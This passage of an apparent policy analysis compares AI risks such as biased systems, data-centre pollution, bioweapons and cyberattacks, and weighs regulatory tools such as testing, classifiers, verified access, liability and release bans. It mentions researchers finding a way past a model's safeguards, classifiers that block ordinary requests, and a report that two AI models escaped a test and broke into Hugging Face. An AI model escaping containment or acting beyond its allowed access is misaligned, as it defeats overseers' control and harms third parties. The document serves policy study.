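| Biased public benefits | Equality and data protection law | Courts, human rights institutes, data protection authorities, state auditors |
| Air pollution | The US Clean Air Act and state permits | The EPA and state environmental agencies |
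| Electricity and land use | Grid connection rules and planning permission | Energy regulators, grid operators and local councils |

These rules leave gaps. The EPA treats fine particles as harmful at any concentration, so a data centre can comply with every limit and still contribute to deaths. Permits can also allow far more pollution than generators usually emit. In 2023, backup generators at Virginia's data centres emitted about 7% of what their permits allowed. Han and colleagues estimate that if a long power cut led these generators to emit the full amount, their pollution would have a health cost of $2.2 billion to $3 billion. The IEA warns that the number of data-centre projects is straining planning and regulatory systems.

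### How far the two agendas compete

Most of the enforcers in the table would have little to do with preventing a biological attack. An employment lawyer who stops working on biased hiring cannot start screening orders for synthetic DNA, and a planning officer cannot test whether a model can break into a company network. Weapons risks fall mainly to security services, health agencies and specialised AI testing institutes.

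The EU's rules make a similar division. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as systemic risks. Bias and environmental damage are not on that list. The AI Act deals with biased hiring mainly through its separate rules for high-risk systems, which national authorities enforce. A European employment regulator can therefore investigate a hiring tool without diverting staff from the office that supervises the most capable models.

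Work on bias and environmental harm does compete with work on weapons risks. A single AI bill may have to cover both, and both need the few people who can test AI models. Checking whether a model recognises a bias test takes much the same skills as checking whether it hides a dangerous ability. In a country with one small AI team, a review of a welfare algorithm could easily delay a test of a new model's cyber abilities. That country would do better to give its equality and energy regulators their own technical staff than to tell them to wait until it has dealt with the weapons risks.

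## Ranking the risks

Even if equality and energy regulators have their own technical staff, a government's AI specialists still have to decide which risks to work on first. Their ranking will depend on their estimates of each risk and on the rule they use to compare those estimates. Different sensible rules can produce different rankings of the same risks.

### Four decision rules

The most familiar rule is to start with the largest expected harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks this way and divide their effort in proportion. The rule counts deaths from common and rare kinds of attack equally. But the ranking can depend almost entirely on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can check.

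A regulator can instead start with the risk that has the worst possible outcome, however unlikely. Societies survive many frauds and learn from them, but they might not recover from the worst epidemic. If nobody knows how likely that epidemic is, it seems reckless to ignore it because someone's best guess is low. The problem with this approach is that almost every risk has a terrible worst case if one imagines enough things going wrong.

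Another approach is to regulate irreversible harms first, because a regulator who wrongly neglects a reversible harm can correct the mistake later. One expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues used this approach to choose top concerns, picking dangers that would be hard to contain once they had spread, such as AI models that can help with cyberattacks or biological engineering. The expert left out privacy breaches because governments and companies would probably bring them under control. But reversibility is a matter of degree. When a coal plant closes, its soot clears from the air within weeks, while its carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for centuries.

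Finally, a regulator can start with the most reducible risk, the one where a given amount of money and staff would prevent the most harm. This is the only rule of the four that depends on what the regulator can achieve. It requires evidence about how well protective measures work, which is even scarcer than evidence about the risks, and it can lead the regulator to favour whatever is easiest to measure.

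Suppose an epidemic has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing two million people, or 2,000 expected deaths a year, and pollution kills 1,000 people every year. The epidemic ranks higher by both expected harm and worst case. But if $10 million could cut either the epidemic risk by 1%, saving 20 lives on average, or pollution deaths by 10%, saving 100, then pollution ranks higher by reducibility.

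### Why likelihood-by-severity grids mislead

Many organisations score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity, multiply the two scores, and start with the highest results. A constant nuisance (5 × 1) then ranks equal to a very unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5). But the severity scores only put outcomes in order, without measuring how much worse one is than another. If level 1 means a few bruises and level 5 means a million deaths, the catastrophe is far more than five times as bad.

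Wide bands can also hide large increases in risk. Experts have forecast that the chance of a major human-caused epidemic could rise from 0.3% to 1.5% a year. If the lowest likelihood band covers everything below 5% a year, the risk would stay in the same place on the grid even though expected deaths would be five times as high.

Averaging severity levels can give the same score to risks with very different expected death tolls. *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, gives each risk an average level. For example, a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm (level 1), 30% of minor harm (2), 30% of substantial harm (3), 15% of severe harm (4) and 5% of catastrophe (5) scores 2.55. On this scale, a risk that is certain to kill 50 people scores 3. A risk with equal chances of harming nobody and killing two million people also scores 3, although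 it kills a million people on average.

The chart's other axis is the probability of at least substantial harm, which is 100% for the 50 certain deaths and 50% for the gamble. An official who followed the chart would therefore deal with the 50 deaths first. Officials can avoid most of these errors by recording deaths, dollars and probabilities as numbers, and by showing the chance of a very large harm separately from the average.

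### How 272 experts rated AI risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks over the five years to 2030, and each expert rated only those in which they claimed expertise.

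For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels of severity. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that those bodies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Assuming no new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm.

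The five risks with the highest average severity were:

- dangerous capabilities, meaning AI models with abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, malfunction or accident (3.49 out of 5)
- competitive dynamics, meaning races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems (3.49)
- weapons and cyberattacks (3.49)
- centralisation of power (3.47)
- false or misleading information (3.44)

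These averages are too close together to rank the risks. The chances of catastrophe differ much more, from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Averaging hides this difference, because two risks can have almost the same average score even when one is far more likely to end in catastrophe.

The chance of catastrophe with and without new measures allows a better comparison:

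| Risk | Without new measures | With pragmatic measures | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% | 7 |
| AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's | 17% | 9% | 8 |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 12% to about 20% | 12% | 8 at most |

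The range for environmental harm is an inference. Its reduction was not among the largest, which were 8 to 10 points, so its starting figure was probably no higher than about 20%.

Dangerous capabilities and weapons rank highest before any new measures. If a regulator ranks the risks by how much remains after the measures, environmental harm ties with them for first, and competitive dynamics drops to last in the table. If the regulator ranks them by how much the measures reduce each risk, competitive dynamics ties with dangerous capabilities for first, weapons rank just behind, and environmental harm is no higher than joint fourth.

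Regulators have reason to adopt the available measures soon where these would reduce a risk substantially, and to look for better ones where a large risk would remain. A regulator who saw only the two 12% figures might give weapons and environmental harm equal attention, although the experts expected affordable measures to reduce the risk from weapons by more.

The ranking by reduction also favours risks that started high, because they have further to fall. In relative terms, pragmatic measures removed 58% of the catastrophic risk from competitive dynamics, 47% from AI with conflicting goals, 44% from dangerous capabilities, 43% from weapons and 39% from centralised power. Weapons no longer stand out on this measure, though competitive dynamics still lead. But in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders, describes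 competitive dynamics as a risk that creates other risks. Much of the harm from a race, such as a cyberattack with a model that its developer released too soon, would therefore appear under another heading.

### Discrimination and environmental harm

Discrimination was not among the five most severe risks. Assuming pragmatic measures are taken, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from unfair discrimination between 5% and 10%, and they gave the same range for the related risk that AI works less well for some groups.

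In written comments explaining the ratings, one expert gave discrimination by AI in hiring, credit, insurance, health care and criminal justice a 70% chance of doing substantial harm and a 30% chance of doing severe harm. Those figures produce an average severity of 3.3, not far below the 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks. A regulator who compared only the averages would think the two risks nearly equal and would miss that this expert saw no chance of catastrophe from discrimination.

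Another expert argued that governments already use AI to discriminate on purpose, with heavy loss of money and lives, and gave the treatment of the Uyghurs in China as an example. This is misuse, and the expert acknowledged that it might belong in a different category, but counted it here because once a government adopts a biased model, the model can harm people in each later case without any further intention. The rating for discrimination therefore combines some misuse with the side effects of ordinary hiring tools.

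One expert expected only minor or moderate environmental harm where companies manage their energy use well. Another considered the environment a top risk because it was in severe trouble before AI and nobody seemed likely to fix it. The second expert may have been rating climate change as a whole, but a regulator of AI needs to know what AI adds. Only 34 participants claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any risk, compared with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks. The 12% is therefore weak evidence that data centres are as likely as weapons to cause a catastrophe.

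### How far to trust the ratings

Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 completed the survey. Other people nominated themselves through a public form. The experts also rated only their own subjects, which may be the ones that worried them most. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with strong records do.

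A larger problem is that catastrophes at the same level are not equally bad. A million deaths and a loss of $100 billion both count as level 5. Han and colleagues' pollution estimates for 2023 put the health cost at about $15 million per death, including related illness. At that rate, a million deaths would cost about $15 trillion, or 150 times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues themselves suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

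MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level that any type of harm might reach, so a series of cyberattacks that cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe even if it killed nobody. One participant spread the $100 billion over five years, counted $20 billion a year as catastrophic, and wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks had already passed that level. Costly cyberattacks may therefore account for much of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and we can't tell from that figure how likely the experts thought a deadly epidemic was.

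The category is also too broad for ranking the misuse risks. It includes malware, biological and chemical weapons, and governments' autonomous weapons, while fraud has its own category. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under either weapons or dangerous capabilities, so adding those two percentages would be wrong.

The study also did not measure tractability, meaning how easily governments and companies can reduce each risk. The experts did not evaluate particular measures, and each could imagine a different set of "pragmatic" policies. One might have pictured mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, and another a voluntary code of conduct. The reductions in the table show how hopeful the experts were, so a regulator would need separate evidence about any actual policy.

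MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's summary page, points out that most established risk management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and require action. Saeri and colleagues cite dam safety as an example. But dam engineers estimate the chance of failure from inspections and records of past failures, while the study's figures are averages of personal beliefs. These averages justify investigating a risk, but they are a poor basis for deciding that it has passed a legal limit.

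The survey also ended before 2026, when AI models became much better at cyberattacks. The same experts might well give different ratings today.

### Forecasters put other causes first

Experts in a different group, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, gave AI a 62% chance of directly causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The institute also asked forecasters with strong records, who gave 70%, and members of the public, who gave 35%.

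Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems that use AI. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon came in a second tier, along with transport accidents. That tier presumably includes biological, chemical and conventional attacks by people using AI, since cyberattacks are ranked separately.

Much of the apparent contradiction between this result and the Delphi study comes from the threshold. An error in a hospital's software or a power grid could plausibly kill 50 people, and such errors are probably more common than successful biological attacks. If the institute had asked about a million deaths, most transport accidents and software errors would have dropped out, and contagious disease would probably have ranked higher. Regulators should therefore decide how large a harm they mean before they ask which cause is most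 likely.

The two groups also disagree about the size of the risk. The panel's experts gave a one-in-four chance that an event of this kind, if it happens by 2050, would happen by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from weapons and cyberattacks alone. The panel's estimate should have been the higher one, because its question covered events that kill at least 50 people, while the Delphi question covered only those that kill at least a million.

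The gap exists partly because the Delphi experts could count losses from many attacks, and harms such as the collapse of democracy, whereas the panel considered single events. But it also suggests that at least one group is badly calibrated, meaning that events it calls 20% likely, for example, happen much more or less often than that.

The panel's estimates for the worst outcomes are much lower. The median expert gave a 1% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030 if AI progresses rapidly, and a 0.08% chance if it progresses slowly. For a catastrophe by 2100, the figures were 10% and 2%. These forecasts include unintended disasters, so we can't tell from them how much of the danger comes from misuse.

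### Epidemics and pollution in the same unit

Expected deaths allow a more direct comparison between biological attack and environmental harm. In the experts' biological forecast, AI as good as top virologists adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. If AI raised that chance by a factor of only 1.4, the laboratory trial's estimate for a beginner's typical task, it would add 0.12 points. The result also depends on how many people an average epidemic of this kind would kill:

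| Source of harm | Assumption | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | AI adds 1.2 points, 100,000 deaths on average | 1,200 |
| Epidemic | AI adds 1.2 points, 1 million deaths on average | 12,000 |
| Epidemic | AI adds 0.12 points, 100,000 deaths on average | 120 |
| Epidemic | AI adds 0.12 points, 1 million deaths on average | 1,200 |
| Air pollution from US data centres, 2028 | AI causes all growth since 2023 | 270 to 830 |

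Epidemics rank first in three of the four cases. Pollution ranks first only if AI adds little to the risk and the size of the average epidemic is at the bottom of the forecast range.

The comparison is uneven, however, because the epidemic deaths could occur anywhere and the pollution deaths are all American. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if an epidemic killed people evenly across the world, about 50 of the 1,200 expected deaths would be American, far fewer than the deaths from pollution. For an official who counted only American deaths, biology would clearly come first only if the average epidemic were expected to kill more than about 1.7 million people worldwide and AI added the full 1.2 points. An epidemic that large is plausible, since Covid-19 killed about seven million people by official counts.

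The pollution figure excludes deaths from climate change, chip manufacturing and data centres in other countries. It also excludes AI's share of the deaths American data centres caused before the recent growth. The epidemic figure excludes attacks that kill fewer than 100,000 people, and it is an average over many years in which, most probably, nothing happens, whereas the pollution kills people every year.

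The two risks are closer in reducibility than these totals suggest. The same biological forecast implies that strong safeguards would prevent at least 1,100 of the 1,200 deaths, but it does not estimate their cost. Han and colleagues' simulated company cut its health cost by about a quarter by moving work between sites. If the whole industry could match that, it would prevent roughly 70 to 210 of the deaths that AI causes in 2028. Moving work this way costs almost nothing, so a government does not have to finish dealing with biological weapons first.

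If a government ranks risks only by deaths, discrimination will come last whatever researchers discover about it. Even the Dutch benefits scandal would score close to zero beside an epidemic. It makes more sense to list violations of people's rights separately, as the law already does, than to decide how many wrongful debts equal one death.

### Ranking the misuse risks

Among the misuse risks, the four decision rules point in these directions:

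| Rule | Which misuse risk comes first | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm, in deaths | Probably contagious biological attack | Evidence that AI adds little to the chance of an epidemic, which could put guns and bombs first |
| Expected harm, in money | Fraud and cyberattack | A realistic chance of an epidemic as costly as Covid-19 |
| Worst case | Contagious biological attack | A plausible way for a cyberattack to stop power and hospitals in many countries for weeks |
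| Irreversibility | Contagious biological attack | Evidence that health services could contain an outbreak quickly |
| Reducibility | Unsettled | Tests of how well each measure works, and what it costs |

Contagious biological attack has the strongest claim to come first because it ranks first under rules based on quite different reasoning. Cyberattack comes next because it is already doing damage, AI's abilities in this field have grown quickly, and governments can observe the results of the measures they try. Fraud costs more money than other reported cybercrime but seldom threatens many lives at once. For now, conventional attacks should rank above chemical ones.

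Ryan Brobst argues in Breaking Defense that conventional and CBRN threats should be treated as similarly important. One of his reasons, which these rules leave out, is that a major terrorist attack carried out with AI's help could lead to sudden, heavy-handed regulation, such as compulsory surveillance of users or limits on distributing models. A fairly small attack could therefore have large political effects, which is a reason to prepare for likely attacks as well as the worst ones. However, Brobst is concerned partly with protecting American AI companies from restrictions, and not every government shares that aim.

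### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics object to putting catastrophes on the same list as present harms. In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. These critics argue that frightening stories draw attention away from people wronged by biased systems, and suit AI companies that would rather discuss hypothetical disasters than their current products.

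Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this argument in three experiments published in *PNAS* in 2025. They showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about catastrophic risks, others about immediate harms such as bias, and others about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophes.

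The experiments are good evidence that one kind of worry does not simply replace another in people's minds. They are weaker evidence about governments. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, and the hours it spends on biological weapons are not available for hiring tools. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect.

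There is little sign that concern about catastrophe has led specialists to ignore other risks. Saeri and colleagues asked all their participants to choose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose them, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if people had picked at random. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only twentieth by severity.

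The argument that catastrophic risks distract from harms such as discrimination and pollution is strongest where the two compete for space in a single AI bill or for the time of one small testing team. Researchers could test it directly by checking whether governments spend less on enforcing discrimination and pollution law after they take up catastrophic risks. Until someone does, neither side can claim the evidence settles the matter.

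### Signs that a ranking is wrong

Any ranking depends on predictions, so a regulator should write down in advance what would count against it. In a Belfer Center paper of October 2026, Stephen Casper and his co-authors do this for terrorism through a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine that a disaster has happened and work out which decisions led to it. They consider how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists using AI. They end with two imagined attacks and nine falsifiable predictions about how the real one may occur. Because the predictions are public, nobody can adjust them afterwards to fit the event.

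But predictions about how the first attack will happen cannot fail until there is one. A regulator also needs signs that could appear sooner.

For biology, the most useful evidence would come from repeating the laboratory trial with current models. If 20% of the beginners with AI completed the core tasks, instead of about 5%, and those without it did no better than before, the case for putting biology first would be much stronger. If the two groups again completed the tasks equally often, despite far better models, a regulator could reasonably move some staff from biology to cyberattacks.

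The FBI's total for cybercrime losses in 2026 will be an early test. The panel's experts expected $31 billion if AI progressed rapidly, so a total well above that would suggest that they had underestimated the threat. A total close to the $20.9 billion of 2025 would suggest that defenders were keeping up.

Conventional attacks should move up the list if investigators find that attackers who used AI killed noticeably more people than similar attackers who did not. Environmental harm should move up if power companies keep old coal plants open to supply data centres, because deaths from pollution could then exceed the estimates for 2028.

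Other mistakes would not show up in any of these figures. People tend to infer future risks from past ones, as Carpenter and colleagues warn, so the most serious error may be leaving a risk off the list. If an attack fits none of a regulator's categories, the regulator should add a new one, but also ask why nobody had thought of the attack and what else the same habits of thought might have left out.

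## Choosing rules for AI developers

After ranking the risks, a regulator must decide what to require of AI developers. A model that could help a terrorist also helps people who develop vaccines, so a rule that blocks the terrorist will often block them too. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this the misuse–use trade-off, and argues for restricting what a model can do, or who may use it, mainly when the harm is severe and nobody can reliably stop it later.

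### When a restriction is worth its cost

A government can intervene before, during or after a misuse. Against fraud, it could restrict the chatbot that writes the scam letter, make banks delay suspicious payments, or prosecute the scammer. It knows more the later it acts, because a customer suddenly transferring her savings to a stranger looks much more suspicious than a request for a polite letter. This is partly why the police mostly punish crimes instead of trying to make them impossible.

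Anderljung and Hazell compare the harm that a restriction prevents with the value it destroys. In simplified form:

ratio = (misuses × harm per misuse × share prevented) ÷ (legitimate uses × value per use × share lost)

A restriction does more good than harm if the ratio of the harm it prevents to the value it loses is above 1. Suppose a chatbot receives a million biology questions a year, and ten come from people planning an attack. Answering each of those ten adds $1 million to expected harm, while answering a legitimate question is worth $10. A filter that blocks 90% of the dangerous questions and 5% of the others prevents $9 million of harm and loses $500,000 of value to users, so the ratio is 18.

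Now suppose the chatbot receives a million requests for persuasive emails, 1,000 of them from swindlers who would each do $100 of damage. A filter catches half of the swindlers and blocks 10% of the legitimate emails, which are worth $1 each. It prevents $50,000 of harm and costs about $100,000 in blocked emails, so the ratio of benefit to cost is about one half. The email filter does more harm than good, even though the chatbot has 100 times as many criminal users as in the previous example.

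Nobody knows how much harm the average dangerous biology question leads to, so the formula is more useful for comparing restrictions than for deciding whether to adopt one. It also overstates a restriction's benefit if a blocked attacker can get the same help from another model.

The case for restriction is strongest for contagious biological attacks, because an epidemic is hard to stop once it has started. It is weakest for fraud, since banks and the police can still act after AI has written a swindler's letter. Cyberattacks fall in between, because software companies can fix flaws but many hospitals and schools are slow to install the fixes.

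### Testing and safeguards

Developers who test a model before release can find dangerous abilities while they can still fix or withhold it. Testing can address any threat for which a good test exists, so far mostly biology and cyberattacks. The only drawback for users is that they get the model later.

A test has failed if outsiders soon find something that the testers missed. This happened with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that within three days of the release, the US government had learned of a way past them that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic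 considers the gap minor, but it shows that even long testing cannot cover everything users will try.

Testing protects people only if someone acts on the results, so a rule on testing usually needs a rule on safeguards as well. One important safeguard is a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking requests and answers. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, fewer dangerous requests get through, but the classifiers also block more programmers doing ordinary work.

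When malicious requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks many more legitimate requests than malicious ones. If one request in 100,000 is malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it blocks about 1,000 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Anderljung and Hazell suggest looking at a user's behaviour over many requests, which shows the user's purpose more clearly. The developer then has to store users' conversations. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this reason, and says the policy hurts its relations with customers.

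Safeguards can fail by letting attackers through or by refusing too many honest users. Developers hear much more about wrongful refusals, because customers complain about them and attackers don't report their successes. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence on both kinds of failure, including the results of outsiders' attempts to get past the safeguards. Some of this evidence must be kept from the public, because some detection methods stop working once attackers know about them. Anderljung and Hazell compare these methods to speed cameras, which catch few drivers who know where the cameras are.

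### Verified access for professionals

If a classifier cannot distinguish a terrorist from a vaccine researcher by the question alone, information about the user may help. Under verified access, a developer checks a user's identity, employer and purpose before unlocking abilities that it blocks for everyone else. For example, Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and offers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

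Vetting users works best in biology and cybersecurity, where identifiable professionals need AI capabilities that would be dangerous in other hands. It can do little about fraud, because no company could vet everyone who wants help writing an email.

Access restrictions mainly burden people without a well-known employer, such as students, self-employed security researchers and scientists at small laboratories in poor countries. Anderljung and Hazell warn that shutting out academics would also make society less able to examine the models it depends on.

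The clearest sign of failure would be an attack through an approved account, whether the approved user turned criminal or somebody else took over the account. Identity checks also reveal little about intent. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's biological cases worked at credible or state-supported institutions and might well have passed such checks. Developers therefore have to keep monitoring users after approving them. Regulators should also look at whom developers turn away, because rejected researchers are easy to overlook.

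### Incident reports and outside evaluators

Incident reports can reveal threats that nobody thought to test for. They have little effect on honest users, apart from some loss of privacy if a report includes their conversations. A reporting rule has failed when the authorities learn of an incident from someone other than the developer.

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The incident was a malfunction, but regulators would also rely on company reports to learn about misuse.

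Companies also publish some cases voluntarily. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel welcomes Anthropic's account of misuse as real evidence in a debate full of hypothetical cases, and is encouraged that the company disrupted the activity. But voluntary accounts are selective, whereas compulsory reports would let a regulator compare developers. If four of five similar companies report attempted misuse and the fifth reports none, the regulator should find out whether the fifth is checking for it.

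Outside evaluators can check the developer's own claims, which matters because a company that wants to sell a model has a reason to judge it safe. In November 2026, an open letter to EU leaders objected that the strictest European duties depend on companies' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and the computing power used in training.

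Evaluators address the same threats as testing, and the main drawback for users is again delay. They need enough independence to publish bad news. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". That would be more convincing in the researchers' own report. The arrangement is not working if evaluators never publish a serious criticism, or if attackers keep using abilities that evaluators missed.

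Evaluators are also scarce. Before the EU's enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the 140 staff in the European Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Liability

Legal liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm, without a regulator having to specify how. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of American credit cards. The law limits what cardholders lose to unauthorised payments, so card companies bear most of the cost and invest in security.

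This approach suits fraud and common cybercrime, where losses are frequent and courts can put a dollar value on them, but it is much weaker against catastrophes. At the rate implied by the pollution estimates, an epidemic that killed a million people would cost about $15 trillion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts Anthropic's value at roughly $1 trillion. A company of that value would be bankrupt after paying the first $1 trillion, so the remaining $14 trillion in damages would give it no further financial reason to prevent the epidemic.

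Victims would also have to show that the AI model made a difference, which investigators have not managed to do for the bombers who consulted chatbots. An EU directive due to apply from 9 December 2026 extends strict product liability to software, including AI, so injured people will not have to prove negligence. They will still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

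Liability may mean higher prices and more refusals for users, since a company worried about lawsuits will block anything that might lead to one. Liability is not working as intended if victims with good evidence keep losing their cases, or if companies find it cheaper to pay compensation than to fix a known fault.

### The power to block a release

A government that can block a model can act against every threat the model poses, but blocking it takes the model away from all of its users. The United States tried something close to this in June 2026.

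On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended access for everyone.

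The government feared that hostile actors could get past the safeguards, as Amazon's researchers had. Anthropic replied that the researchers had obtained nothing dangerous. Anthropic also tested older and weaker models, and they could find the same software flaws. One of those models was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that the order did not apply to.

On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later, and the public regained access on 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, and to assign staff to help with the tests.

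The order was badly targeted by the standard of the misuse–use trade-off, because the shutdown affected honest users as much as attackers, and attackers could turn to other models. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have cut off foreign hospitals but not American criminals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

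The government had some justification, though. It had to decide quickly, and it could reverse a shutdown but not a successful attack. Most of the public evidence that the problem was minor comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial reason to say so.

Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating how serious a gap in a model's safeguards is. The rating would depend on how much the gap adds to what existing tools can do (its marginal risk), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could discover it. If the government had applied such a scale in June, it might have asked for a repair instead of shutting the models down.

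### The law in December 2026

The EU has the broadest rules in force. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which automatically include general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models against cyberattack.

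A code of practice gives more detail, and developers can follow it to show that they comply. Those who sign it commit to a written framework for keeping risks acceptable, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says they must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Ordinary fraud, guns and bombs are not among the four, though developers must also look for other large-scale risks. The law firm BCLP notes that developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

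The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict the sale of a model, withdraw it or recall it. A panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

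So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice". The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and reports that they went to more than 30 companies. That month a Commission spokesman said publicly that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to say this in connection with actual incidents. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent incidents.

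In the United States, the main binding rules come from states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They need not hire outside evaluators, but must disclose the extent of any outside evaluation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

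| Law or bill | Status | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's frontier law | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Schatz–Warner bill in the US Senate | Introduced in September 2026 | $250,000 per violation per day |

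For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the EU's largest fine would be $1.5 billion and California's would be about $1 million. A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would fine the company $91 million for a violation that lasted a year. The bill would also create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department.

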